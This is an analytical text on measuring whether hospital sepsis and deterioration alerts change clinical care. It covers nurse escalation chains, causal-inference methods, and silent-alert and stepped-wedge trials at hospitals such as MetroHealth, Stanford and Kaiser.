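At rates of 85%, 80% and 75%, only 51 of the 100 patients with sepsis get treatment through the alert, though each rate would look respectable on a dashboard. If every step had a rate of 90%, the number would still be only 73.

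The nurses' filtering also helps, because doctors hear about 153 patients instead of 500, and 44% of those patients have sepsis instead of 20%. But 32 correct alerts never reach a doctor. Nurses didn't respond to 15 of them, and looked at the other 17 but decided not to call. Delivering the alerts differently could help only with the 15 that got no response.

The product leaves out patients whom doctors treat without hearing from the nurse. If doctors recognise sepsis in 12 of those 32 patients, 63 patients get treatment, but the alerts did not lead to the extra 12 treatments. The three rates also affect one another. If the hospital tells nurses to escalate every alert they respond to, doctors will get 425 calls, only 20% of them about patients with sepsis, and will probably act on a smaller share of the calls.

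Summary ratios can hide where alerts stop. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* reports one medical evaluation for every five alerts and one sepsis diagnosis for every 4.1 patients evaluated, or about one diagnosis per 20 alerts. The four in five alerts that led to no evaluation may all have been false alarms that someone sensibly screened out, or some may have been missed cases. The ratios can't show which, because a patient whom no doctor evaluates is unlikely to get a diagnosis.

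To measure the chain, a hospital needs a time stamp for each step. The emergency department in *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* required time stamps for when the alarm arrived, when the nurse finished the assessment, and when the nurse notified the doctor. *Evaluation of Sepsis Alert Applications* describes a system of 34 hospitals that wanted nurses to notify the provider within 60 minutes, and the notification rate varied among them. This rate covers only the middle of the chain, so a hospital could do well on it even if its doctors did little in response.

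### Cleveland: the nurse's response and the patient's condition

*It Takes Two to Make It Right* (Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer, 2025) studies how nurses' responses to sepsis alerts affect whether physicians carry out the recommended steps of care (process compliance). The researchers worked with University Hospitals in Cleveland, Ohio, whose chief innovation officer and chief quality officer at the time sponsored the project. *Sepsis* (MacLellan, DelVecchio and Bhavsar, 2015), a presentation by the hospital system's staff, lists one large referral hospital, ten wholly owned community medical centres and about 5,000 affiliated doctors and other providers.

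Simply comparing patients whose nurse responded with the rest would be misleading, because everyone pays more attention to patients who look sicker. A nurse may act because a patient looks grey or is newly confused, even if nobody has charted it. Comparing confirmed alerts with others at Johns Hopkins has the same problem.

*It Takes Two to Make It Right* cites research on instrumental variables, control functions and mediation, three tools that economists and statisticians use for problems of this kind. An instrumental variable is something that changes the nurse's response but has no other connection to what the doctor does. Suppose, hypothetically, that the number of other patients a nurse has is such a variable. Nurses with few patients respond in time to 80% of alerts, and doctors complete the recommended care for 50% of the patients. Nurses with many patients respond in time to 60%,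 and doctors complete the care for 46%. The estimated effect of a timely response is then

$$\frac{0.50-0.46}{0.80-0.60}=0.20$$

or 20 percentage points. It applies only to alerts where the nurse's workload made the difference between responding and not responding. For an alert that every nurse would answer, or that none would, the calculation gives no information.

A control function uses the same variable differently. The analyst first predicts each nurse's response from her workload and the patient's recorded condition, then adds the unexplained part of the response to the model of the doctor's compliance. That part represents whatever the nurse noticed that wasn't in the record. Mediation analysis divides the effect of one event on another into the part that passes through an intermediate step, such as the nurse's call, and the part that doesn't.

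The first two tools depend on the quality of the variable behind them, and workload is a doubtful one. Busy nurses often work alongside busy doctors. Nurses also draw the cultures and give the antibiotics, so a heavy workload can delay care that the doctor ordered promptly. Measuring the time to the doctor's orders, instead of to the blood draw or the infusion, would deal with the second problem but not the first.

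### San Diego: what the nurses answered

The University of California, San Diego, logs nurses' answers to alerts from COMPOSER, a neural network that estimates every hour whether an emergency patient will develop sepsis in the next four hours. If a patient's data differ too much from the cases it learned from, COMPOSER labels the patient "indeterminate" and raises no alarm. The developers set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases. Earlier work had found a positive predictive value of 20.1% at that level.

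The alert went live in two emergency departments on 7 December 2022. When a nurse opened the chart of a patient above the threshold, a pop-up showed the main factors behind the model's prediction and offered three answers: no infection suspected, sepsis treatment or workup in progress, or "will notify MD immediately". According to *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, nurses chose to notify the doctor for about 55% of alerts and left without answering for about 5.9%. The other two answers therefore made up about 39%.

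The departments had about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. The pattern of nurses' answers stayed steady over five months, which is encouraging, but a nurse who gets an alert every two or three weeks has little chance to develop alert fatigue.

"Will notify" records the nurse's intention, and the log stores it before she has contacted anyone. She could message the doctor from within the pop-up, which would leave a time stamp, or tell the doctor in person. Her answer also silenced the alert for 12 hours. If she then had to help another patient and forgot to call, the software would not remind her that shift, and the log would show a successful escalation.

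The researchers compared how long patients with sepsis waited from triage to antibiotics, depending on how the nurse answered the alert. They adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, organ-failure score and how busy the department was. The table gives the differences in hours, apparently relative to alerts that nobody answered.

| Nurse's answer | Alert then silent for | Difference in time to antibiotics (95% CI) |
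|---|---|---|
| No infection suspected | 8 hours | −13.2 (−26.6 to 0.1) |
| Treatment or workup in progress | 12 hours | −19.2 (−33.7 to −4.6) |
| Will notify MD immediately | 12 hours | −20.0 (−32.4 to −7.5) |

For an 80-year-old man with a few other illnesses and a low organ-failure score, the model predicts antibiotics 7.7 hours after triage if the nurse says she will notify the doctor, and 14.5 hours if she suspects no infection. The researchers consider this a plausible mechanism for the lower death rate they report.

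But nurses escalate the patients they think are infected, and the doctor can often see the same signs. When a nurse suspects no infection, the patient's sepsis may be hard to recognise, and such patients wait longer for antibiotics in any hospital. In the middle row of the table, treatment or workup was already in progress, so the alert could prompt little further action, yet antibiotics came almost as early as they did after nurses said they would notify the doctor. Most of the 20-hour difference must therefore come from differences between the patients in each answer group.

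The unanswered group is also very small. Of roughly 1,100 alerts over five months, about 65 (5.9%) went unanswered. If a fifth of those patients had sepsis, the baseline is about 13 people, which would help explain the wide confidence intervals.

### The 17% fall in deaths

The study's best-known result, a 17% relative fall in deaths among patients with sepsis, comes from comparing the 145 days after launch with the 705 days before. Both departments switched on the alert at the same time, so neither could serve as a control. The researchers used data from the earlier period to model how the death rate varied with the season, the number of patients, COVID-19 and how ill the patients were. They then used the model to predict what the death rate would have been without the alert.

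The observed death rate was 10.3% before launch and 9.5% after, a relative fall of about 8%. The model predicted that without the alert the rate would have risen to 11.4% (95% interval 9.8–13.0%), and the 17% is the relative difference between that prediction and the observed 9.5%. More than half of the estimated benefit therefore comes from the predicted rise. The prediction may be right, because the alert ran from December to April and sepsis deaths tend to be higher in winter. But it was based on only one full earlier winter and part of another, both during the pandemic.

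The estimate amounts to 22 lives saved among 1,152 patients with sepsis, which is a lot for the number of alerts. With a positive predictive value of 20%, the roughly 1,100 alerts would have reached about 225 patients with sepsis. The pop-up didn't fire if staff had already started the sepsis bundle. At the predicted death rate, about 26 of those 225 patients would have died without the alerts, so the alerts would have had to prevent 22 of 26 deaths. Even if patients with alerts were twice as likely to die as the others, the alerts would have had to prevent more than 40% of their deaths. Either the alerts were much more accurate than earlier work suggested, or something else contributed. The researchers suggest that the launch may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general.

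Changes in who counted as septic could also have lowered the death rate. The label required a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, so treating more borderline patients would have added milder cases to the group. The number of patients with sepsis rose from 7.2 a day before launch to 7.9 after, while sepsis deaths stayed at about 0.75 a day. More sepsis in winter could also explain the increase. The typical organ-failure score and lactate level didn't change, which is evidence against a large influx of mild cases.

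The fall in deaths was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, a safety-net hospital for poorer patients. The share of patients who got antibiotics on time was 84.6%, only slightly above the expected 82.8%. Completion of the whole sepsis bundle rose more, from 48.4% to 53.4%. The researchers didn't examine what happened to patients without sepsis, so the study can't show how many unnecessary antibiotics the alerts caused.

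Silencing alerts in some departments during the same months would have given a better comparison. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the protocol of a trial in which alerts also go from nurse to doctor, includes such a comparison by masking alerts on control wards. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version of San Diego's COMPOSER that uses a language model to assess other diagnoses when COMPOSER's score is uncertain, so response rates from the first version may not apply to it.

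### An alert that can notify the team itself

An alert log records escalation better if the software sends the message. *Analysis of a new best-practice advisory on time to initiation of antibiotics* (Chanas, Volles and colleagues, 2018) studied one such pop-up, for septic shock in a surgical intensive care unit. It fired when a patient had both a blood-culture order and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) within 24 hours. The nurse or provider who triggered it could then send an automatic notification to the intensive care team.

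Clicking such a button sends the message immediately, so the analyst doesn't have to trust that a promised call was made. A missing message is still ambiguous, because in intensive care the doctor may be standing at the same bed, or the person who triggered the pop-up may be the one who would order the antibiotic.

When the advisory triggered, someone had already suspected infection and ordered a culture, and the patient was already being treated for low blood pressure, so the advisory could speed up the next step but could hardly be the first sign of trouble. Chanas and colleagues used time to starting antibiotics as their outcome. For surgical patients, an analyst also has to check which antibiotics they were already receiving. A patient on a routine antibiotic after an operation may need a broader one, in which case the meaningful response is a change of drug.

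The medication record can show such a change, but the analyst has to define it beforehand, for example as a new intravenous antibiotic that covers additional bacteria and is ordered within three hours of the notification. Stopping an antibiotic after cultures come back negative is also a change, but should be counted separately.

### Kaiser Permanente: screening before the ward sees anything

In Kaiser Permanente's hospitals in Northern California, a nurse who isn't on the ward is the first to assess an alert. The Advance Alert Monitor scores ward patients every hour for their risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care, from any cause. The alert threshold is a risk of at least 8% in the next 12 hours (Escobar, 2020, *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*). At that threshold, the model identifies 49% of deteriorating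 patients and produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

Two hospitals piloted the system with scores on dashboards visible to clinicians. Kaiser removed the scores from the ward dashboards before extending the system to 19 more hospitals (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020, *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*). Specially trained nurses now monitor the alerts remotely, day and night. When an alert fires, the remote nurse reviews the chart and contacts a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who has no regular patients. The rapid-response nurse assesses the patient and calls the doctor, and the remote nurse later checks that the follow-up happened. The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year across 21 hospitals, roughly two per hospital per day.

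This adds a step to the chain, which by itself would lose more alerts. If three people each pass on or act on 90% of correct alerts, 27% still lead to no action. Kaiser guards against this by keeping the remote nurse responsible for the alert after she hands it over, so she can follow up on a call that led to nothing. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a description by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, reports that rapid-response nurses comply with the required steps more than 90% of the time. To comply, the nurse must enter a standard phrase in the record within three hours, documenting her assessment and actions. This is more informative than the acknowledgements at the Mayo Clinic, but it doesn't show whether the doctor changed the treatment.

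Escobar credits remote monitoring with protecting ward staff from alert fatigue. The staff do see fewer alerts, but the study did not measure fatigue. The remote nurses see all of the alerts, so any test for fatigue has to include those nurses, for instance by checking whether they pass on a smaller share of correct alerts after a busy few hours. An analyst who looked only at the ward's records would find almost no alerts and could mistake that for success.

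Hiding the scores also changes the risk of overreliance. A ward nurse can't be reassured by a low score she never sees, but she may check a quiet patient less often if she knows someone is watching remotely.

The evidence on deaths is stronger than San Diego's because the 19 hospitals started the programme at different times between August 2016 and January 2019, so the researchers could compare hospitals running it with hospitals still waiting for it. They also calculated scores retrospectively for every patient, so the comparison group consisted of patients who would have triggered an alert. Within 30 days, 15.8% of patients with an alert died in hospitals running the programme, compared with 20.4% of the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for trends over time and for how ill the patients were, the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence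 interval 0.78–0.90).

The researchers couldn't find the reason for the improvement in the records. They saw no clinically significant differences between the groups in vital-sign measurements, treatments or changes in patients' care directives, and they couldn't tell from the data exactly what clinicians did after an alert, or when. Practical considerations mostly determined the order in which hospitals joined, and only the first three joined in random sequence. Escobar accepts that a broad change in the hospitals' culture might explain the improvement. The programme may well have saved lives, but we can't tell from its records how much of the benefit came from the model, the remote nurses or the extra rapid-response staff.

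That staff is expensive. According to AHRQ, Kaiser needed the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses at each hospital. WellSpan, another health system AHRQ describes, first sent sepsis alerts to a team of on-site nurses. Deaths fell and staff completed more of the sepsis bundle, but the improvement didn't last once the team took on other duties. WellSpan then moved the work to remote nurses.

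## Trials that sent alerts for some patients and silenced them for others

The San Diego and Kaiser studies had to use earlier months, or hospitals still waiting for the programme, to estimate what would have happened without alerts. Silent alerts allow a more direct estimate, because the log records when each one would have appeared and an analyst can apply the same response window to silent and displayed alerts.

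If alerts are shown or silenced at random, both groups should contain about the same share of patients who were going to get antibiotics anyway. The difference in response rates between the groups then estimates the effect of displaying the alert.

To preserve that protection, the analyst has to keep every patient in the group that chance assigned, including those whose displayed alert nobody opened. Removing them would leave only patients with attentive doctors in the alert group. Subgroups are safe if they are defined by events before the alert fired, such as an earlier antibiotic order, because displaying the alert can't have changed those events.

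### The Epic Sepsis Model at MetroHealth

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of this kind with the first version of Epic's model. The trial ran from August to December 2019 in the main emergency department of MetroHealth, a safety-net health system in Cleveland.

The hospital first ran the model silently for nine months, according to a presentation by the trial's leader (Tarabichi 2021, *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*). At a threshold of 5, the model flagged 1,644 emergency visits, and in 53.6% of them the alert fired before staff gave antibiotics. Showing staff the alert could therefore have sped up the first dose in only about half of these visits.

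In the trial, the last digit of a patient's internal record number determined the group. For one group, an alert notified a pharmacist and put a flag on the track board (the screen that lists the department's patients). The flag did not interrupt anyone. For the other group, the software only recorded the time of the alert. According to Cheney's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, the pharmacist reviewed the chart and spoke with the doctor, and if they suspected sepsis, helped to speed up the blood tests, antibiotics and fluids.

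The table shows medians, except in the first and last rows.

| | Alert displayed | Alert silent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 285 | 313 | |
| Arrival to alert | 1.0 hours | 1.2 hours | |
| Arrival to antibiotic | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Arrival to antibiotic, if the alert came first | 2.7 hours | 3.6 hours | 0.001 |
| Alert to antibiotic order | 0.6 hours | 1.4 hours | 0.043 |
| Order to antibiotic | 0.4 hours | 0.7 hours | 0.001 |
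| Days alive and out of hospital, of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Died within 28 days | 17 (6.0%) | 31 (9.9%) | 0.077 |

The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 42 minutes shorter for patients whose alerts were displayed. Their alerts also fired slightly sooner after arrival, which the display can't have caused, so this figure may slightly exaggerate the effect. The time from alert to order avoids this problem and was still clearly shorter. This is much stronger evidence of a response to alerts than the 1.85 hours at Johns Hopkins, because doctors' own suspicions did not determine which group patients were in.

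The trial doesn't show that the flag alone would have worked. In the displayed group, antibiotics took about half as long to be delivered after a doctor ordered them. A pharmacist can speed up that step, but a flag can do little to. A hospital that installs the flag without involving pharmacists might see a smaller benefit.

The pharmacist's role may also explain how the model could speed up treatment here even though the same version was no better than chance at Michigan before clinicians' first order. A pharmacist can hurry along an antibiotic that the doctor already wants, even if the model hasn't detected anything the doctor missed.

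It is less clear whether faster treatment explains the extra days alive and out of hospital. The correlation between time to antibiotics and this outcome was only −0.18, so time to antibiotics accounts for about 3% of the variation in the outcome.

The evidence on needless treatment is weaker. Similar shares of patients received antibiotics in both groups (67.7% and 70%), and the groups did not differ in fluids or in diagnoses of *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that often follows antibiotics. A large rise in prescribing is therefore unlikely. But with groups this small, the trial could have missed a true increase of 5 percentage points, or about 14 extra courses among the 285 patients.

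Equal total antibiotic use can also hide extra treatment of patients without an infection, and the trial's published results don't compare antibiotic use separately for patients with and without sepsis. The time to antibiotics can't show needless treatment either, since getting an antibiotic 42 minutes sooner doesn't help a patient who doesn't need one.

### Text pages on Stanford's wards

A randomised trial on the medical and surgical wards of Stanford's hospital, begun in 2014 and published in 2019, found no such response. Its alert fired when a patient had a sign of suspected infection, a sign of organ dysfunction and at least three standard signs of inflammation. The software randomised each hospital stay, sending the alert as a text page for 595 patients and logging it silently for 528.

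The page went to a "crisis nurse", trained in intensive care, who helped with worsening patients throughout the hospital. Doctors on the medical teams received it too, but the surgical teams had opted out. The page gave the bed number and latest vital signs but did not recommend any treatment. Recipients were supposed to go to the bedside and decide together whether the patient had severe sepsis. If the doctors were unavailable, the nurse could order blood cultures and a repeat lactate test.

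Within three hours of the alert, 35.0% of patients in the paged group had a new antibiotic order, compared with 36.7% in the silent group. The excess response was −1.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to +4. Patients in the paged group were slightly more likely to get lactate tests (14.1% against 10.8%) and intravenous fluids (23.7% against 19.9%), but chance could explain both differences. Deaths in hospital within 30 days were similar, at 6.2% and 6.8%.

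The researchers gave several reasons for the lack of effect:

- About 66% of patients in each group were already on broad-spectrum antibiotics when the alert fired.
- Doctors had often recognised the sepsis first. In a survey about alerts that chart review had confirmed as correct, 58% of 26 doctors said that the alert did not reflect a real change in the patient's condition.
- Some alerts were wrong, and doing nothing was the right response. Reviewers judged 63 of 98 sampled alerts to be correct.
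- The hospital's quality committee ended the randomisation early so that every eligible patient could have the alert. The trial had 1,123 patients instead of the planned 3,000.

The first two reasons are the most convincing. The alert's criteria included doctors' orders, so, like Epic's first version, the alert could partly reflect a suspicion that someone had already acted on. The small sample probably matters less. The researchers had assumed that 40% of alerts would be correct and that alerts would raise prescribing by 10 points among patients with correct alerts, or 4 points overall. About 64% of the sampled alerts were correct, so by the same reasoning the overall increase should have been about 6 points, which is outside the confidence interval.

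The outcome measure may also have missed a response to the alerts. In both groups, patients who got a new antibiotic order outnumbered those who were not on broad-spectrum antibiotics when the alert fired, so some of the orders must have changed or added to existing treatment. Doctors make such changes for many reasons, including culture results. A separate analysis of the third of patients who were not on broad-spectrum antibiotics would have been a better test. Randomisation allows this because their treatment status was fixed before the alert. At MetroHealth, the clearest difference in time to antibiotics was in a similar subgroup.

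The survey also found that doctors who recognise sepsis don't always give the recommended care. Only 2 of the 26 doctors gave the full recommended volume of fluid. The others mostly worried about overloading the patient with fluid or thought the blood pressure wasn't low enough to need it.

### When the same clinicians treat both groups

At MetroHealth and Stanford, the same clinicians could treat patients from both groups. A doctor who gets several sepsis alerts may start checking lactate earlier in all patients, including those whose alerts are silenced. Trialists call this contamination, and it usually makes the alerts look less effective than they are because the comparison group gets some of the benefit.

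If a share $c$ of patients with silent alerts receive the care they would have had with a displayed alert, the measured excess response is

$$E_{\text{measured}}=(1-c)\,E_{\text{true}}$$

Suppose staff treat 30% of patients after a displayed alert and would treat 22% if the hospital had no alerts. The true excess response is 8 percentage points. If $c$, the share of this effect that carries over to patients whose alerts are silenced, is 25%, staff will treat 24% of the silent group and the measured excess will be only 6 points. If the alerts taught every doctor to recognise sepsis without them, the measured excess could be zero.

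Contamination can also make alerts look more effective. If staff come to rely on the track board, they may take a missing flag as a sign that the patient is safe, even though half of the alerts are silent. They might then treat only 20% of the silent group, fewer than they would without any system, and the measured excess would rise to 10 points. This overreliance would appear in the trial as a benefit of the alert. Similarly, if pharmacists spend more time on flagged patients, the others may wait longer. Neither trial shows how large these effects were. Learning seems the more likely effect at Stanford, where the hospital taught its care teams about severe sepsis and its treatment before and during the trial.

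An analyst can check for contamination by tracking how quickly staff treat patients whose alerts are silenced. If staff apply what they learn from displayed alerts to these patients, treatment should get faster over the course of the trial, and doctors who have received many displayed alerts should treat these patients faster than newly arrived colleagues do. A hospital that logged silent alerts before the trial can also compare that period with the trial's silent group, though other things may have changed in between.

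A trial that silences half of the alerts also halves the burden on staff, so it can miss fatigue that would appear with every alert switched on. MetroHealth displayed 285 alerts, little more than two a day for the whole department. Tarabichi told Cheney that nobody had reported alert fatigue, but that is weak evidence about a ward that gets dozens of alerts a day.

Switching alerts on and off for everyone at once avoids having patients with and without alerts in the department together. Leisman, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, alternated weekly between sending and withholding reminder pages. The reminders were for patients who were within an hour of a deadline and whose clinicians had already said that sepsis was likely but had not completed the three-hour treatment bundle. Clinicians completed the orders on time for 29.6% of 670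 patients in the paging group and 21.1% of 707 in the control group, an excess response of 8.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.9–13.1).

Habits can still carry over from one week to the next, but if this mainly improves care in the weeks without pages, the true effect is larger than 8.5 points. Unlike Stanford's trial, this one selected patients for whom doctors still had something left to do. It also provides a rough check on needless treatment, because doctors stopped antibiotics within 48 hours for 35.1% of the paging group and 33.4% of controls. The pages therefore don't seem to have made early stopping much more common, but about a third of patients in both groups may not have needed a full course.

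### London: silent first, then visible

A hospital can reduce contamination further by running all of its alerts silently before it shows any. Imperial College Healthcare, a London hospital network, did this with an alert from the health-record company Cerner. *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a London multisite hospital network* (Honeyford, Cooke and colleagues, 2019) compared patients whose alerts ran silently with those whose alerts were visible. The network introduced the visible alerts in phases but did not randomise the order.

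Among emergency patients who needed antibiotics, the odds of getting them within an hour of the alert were 71% higher when the alert was visible than when it was silent (odds ratio 1.71, 95% confidence interval 1.57–1.87). Conference slides by Honeyford, Costelloe and colleagues, *Evaluating a digital sepsis alert in a multi-site hospital*, give the underlying rates as 44.7% with visible alerts and 36.9% with silent ones, a difference of about 8 percentage points. Those rates correspond to an odds ratio of 1.38. The larger published figure may come from the weighting the researchers used to adjust for differences in age, other illnesses and severity, or from changes in the analysis.

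Measuring only patients who needed antibiotics can also distort the comparison. If the researchers identified these patients by the treatment they received, an alert that led doctors to give antibiotics immediately to patients without an infection would raise the share treated on time. Measuring the share of all patients with an alert who received antibiotics would reveal this change.

Patients with visible alerts also had 24% lower odds of dying in hospital within 30 days, and the death rate fell from 6.4% to 5.1%. But the hospitals introduced other changes alongside the alert. According to Health Data Management's *Digital alert helps speeds sepsis treatment in test at London system*, when a clinician confirmed a suspicion of sepsis, the record offered a treatment plan that included tests, fluids and a suitable antibiotic. The slides suggest that training staff to use the alert may itself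 have worked as sepsis training. Honeyford and colleagues accept they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the alerts and how much from other efforts the alerts encouraged.

### SCREEN: switching on wards in random order

The SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia also began with silent alerts, but it randomised when they became visible on each ward. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, randomly assigned 45 wards in five hospitals to nine groups of five. In this stepped-wedge design, one group switched from silent to visible alerts roughly every two months between October 2019 and July 2021, until all had switched. The alert fired when a patient reached two points on qSOFA, which adds a point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state.

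Randomising wards reduces contamination because many nurses work mainly on one ward, so at any given time they mostly work either with visible alerts or without them. Wards also never switch back to silent alerts, so the habits staff learn from visible alerts can't affect their own ward's comparison period, as they could if the ward alternated between silent and visible alerts each week. Doctors who cover several wards and nurses who work extra shifts elsewhere can still carry habits between wards.

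The price is that patients on one ward resemble one another and share the same staff, so each adds less information than an independent patient would. In a simple ward-randomised trial, the required sample grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of patients per ward and $\rho$ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 20 patients per ward and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the trial needs nearly twice as many patients. A stepped-wedge trial recovers some of this loss by comparing each ward with itself, but it then has to separate the effect of the alert from changes over time.

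Critical Care Reviews, a site that summarises trials, gives the responses among patients who triggered an alert. The differences in the table are simple subtractions.

| | Alert visible | Alert silent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 4,299 | 5,394 | |
| Acknowledged by a nurse | 73.4% | 12.2% | 61.2 points |
| Acknowledged by a doctor | 72.3% | 12.7% | 59.6 points |
| Lactate test within 12 hours | 14.2% | 10.3% | 3.9 points |
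| Intravenous fluids within 12 hours | 14.4% | 6.8% | 7.6 points |
| Blood culture during the ward stay | 60.3% | 49.9% | 10.4 points |
| New antibiotic during the ward stay | 80.8% | 72.2% | 8.6 points |

Doctors acknowledged almost three-quarters of the visible alerts, but only about one in seven patients with visible alerts had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with one in ten patients with silent alerts. A hospital that relied on acknowledgements would greatly overestimate how much the alerts changed care. The differences in cultures and antibiotics are larger, but those figures cover the whole ward stay, so some of the orders may have come days after the alert.

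Staff can acknowledge only the alerts they see, so the 12–13% acknowledgement rate in the silent group is direct evidence of contamination, meaning that some patients in that group had visible alerts. The researchers analysed patients by the first ward they entered, and some probably moved to a ward with visible alerts or were still in hospital when their own ward switched. If 13% of the silent group received the same care as patients with visible alerts, the 7.6-point difference in fluids would imply a true effect of about 8.7 points.

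The patients with alerts may also have differed between the groups, because 17.6% of patients triggered a silent alert but only 14.6% triggered a visible one. Patients on wards with visible alerts were admitted later on average, during a pandemic, and 11.8% of all patients on those wards had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% on wards with silent alerts. Arabi and colleagues adjusted for time and for differences between wards, and still found that lactate tests (relative risk 1.30) and fluids (2.17) were more common after visible alerts.

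The result for deaths depends much more on the adjustment. In the screening group, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% in the other group. After adjustment, the risk was 15% lower with screening (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77–0.93). The adjusted result could be right if the later patients were sicker, but the benefit appears only after adjustment, and deaths during a pandemic are hard to model.

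SCREEN also found a possible harm from extra treatment. The adjusted odds of a new *C. difficile* infection were 30% higher with screening, though new infections with drug-resistant bacteria were less common. The trial needed its 60,055 patients to detect such rare events. About 0.5% of the patients without screening had a new *C. difficile* infection. At that rate, about three of MetroHealth's 598 patients would have had one, far too few to show whether the alerts did harm.

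Other trials that randomised groups of patients found different effects of alerts on treatment. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, describes a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues of a visible septic-shock alert, in which the rates of early treatment were almost the same, at 39.0% and 38.9%. In a Thai hospital, an alert raised the share of sepsis patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*. The median time from triage to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. Many patients in the Thai trial got antibiotics close to the one-hour limit, so a small change in timing could bring many more of them within it.

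### CONCERN: a score with few explicit responses

Some systems, such as CONCERN, show a score continuously without asking anyone to respond. CONCERN predicts deterioration from patterns in how nurses document their patients. Worried nurses tend to watch a patient more closely and write more comments, but colleagues rarely view these comments, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. The display is meant to show the nurses' concern to the whole team, especially the doctors. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, a trial protocol, describes a cluster-randomised test at two sites. The outcomes are deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unexpected transfers to intensive care and readmissions.

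Because the score doesn't interrupt anyone, its logs can show that somebody opened a screen containing it but include few explicit responses. A doctor may glance at a patient list 30 times in a shift without reading the scores, or notice a high score and go straight to the bedside without clicking. Counting views would overstate the response in the first case and miss it in the second.

The silent comparison still works if the analyst chooses a score level in advance and starts the response window when a patient first reaches it, whether or not the ward can see the score. The analyst then counts orders, transfers and rapid-response calls as responses. With CONCERN, the window has to start at the first crossing because a nurse who sees a high score may check and document the patient more often, and the extra documentation can raise the score again. Later scores would no longer be comparable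 between wards that see the score and wards that don't, even if the patients were equally ill.

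## Stanford: comparing patients just above and just below the alert threshold

Most hospitals show staff every alert once the system goes live, so they have no silent alerts from the same months for comparison. They can instead compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. If an alert fires at a score of 65, a patient who peaks at 65.2 triggers it and one who peaks at 64.8 doesn't, although the only difference between them may be a slightly faster pulse. If care changes abruptly at the threshold, the alert is the likely cause. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

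Cattaneo and Titiunik (2026), in *Regression Discontinuity Approaches to Evaluate Threshold-Guided Interventions in Observational Studies*, illustrate this comparison with a study by Goulden and colleagues of whether the contrast dye used in some CT scans damages the kidneys. The study covered 156,028 emergency patients who had a blood test for a suspected clot in the lungs. Patients above the test's cutoff were much more likely to get a CT scan with the dye. They were also about 60 years old on average, compared with 50 for patients below the cutoff, so comparing all patients above and below it would have mixed the effects of dye and age. The age difference was much smaller among patients close to the cutoff.

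### The jump and the ratio

Let $X$ be the patient's score, $c$ the threshold and $Y$ the response or outcome, such as whether a doctor examined the patient. The jump at the threshold is

$$\tau_Y=\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]$$

The first term is the average of $Y$ as scores approach the threshold from above, and the second is the average as they approach it from below. Few patients score very close to 65, so the analyst fits one straight line to the patients within a chosen distance (the bandwidth) above the threshold and another to those within the same distance below it. The gap between the lines at the threshold estimates the jump. With a smaller bandwidth, the patients being compared are more alike, but there are fewer of them.

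Crossing the threshold may only raise the chance of an alert. A rule may suppress some alerts above it, and some patients below it may cross a little later. Cattaneo, Keele and Titiunik (2023), in *A Guide to Regression Discontinuity Designs in Medical Applications*, give the usual remedy, which is to divide by the jump in the share of patients who get an alert, $\tau_D$:

$$\tau_F=\frac{\tau_Y}{\tau_D}$$

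Suppose the share of patients whom a doctor examines jumps by 12 percentage points at the threshold, while the share with an alert jumps from 20% to 80%. The estimated effect of an alert on the chance of being examined is then 12 / 0.6, or 20 percentage points. This is the same calculation as in the Cleveland example, with the threshold in place of the nurse's workload, so the estimate applies only to patients whose alert depended on which side of the threshold they fell.

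### Stanford's deterioration alert

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used this design to evaluate an alert on four general medicine units at Stanford Hospital. The alert used the Epic Deterioration Index, which combines 31 measures from the health record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes.

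The hospital chose a threshold of 65 after testing the score on 6,232 hospital stays. According to the study protocol by Holdsworth, Kling and colleagues (2021), *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, about one in five flagged patients went on to need intensive care or the rapid response team (the hospital's emergency team for ward patients) within 6 to 18 hours. The score caught only about one in five of these events.

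When a patient's score reached 65, the alert went to both the nurse and the doctor. It prompted them to hold a huddle and use a checklist to discuss why the patient might be getting worse and what to do. They didn't have to order any particular treatment. In an interview with Stanford Medicine (2024), the study's senior researcher said the model was not completely accurate, but accurate enough to justify a conversation.

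The study covered 9,938 patients between January 2021 and November 2022. Its main outcome was an escalation of care, defined as a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The running variable, which places each patient above or below the threshold, was the patient's highest score during the stay, excluding any scores after an escalation or death.

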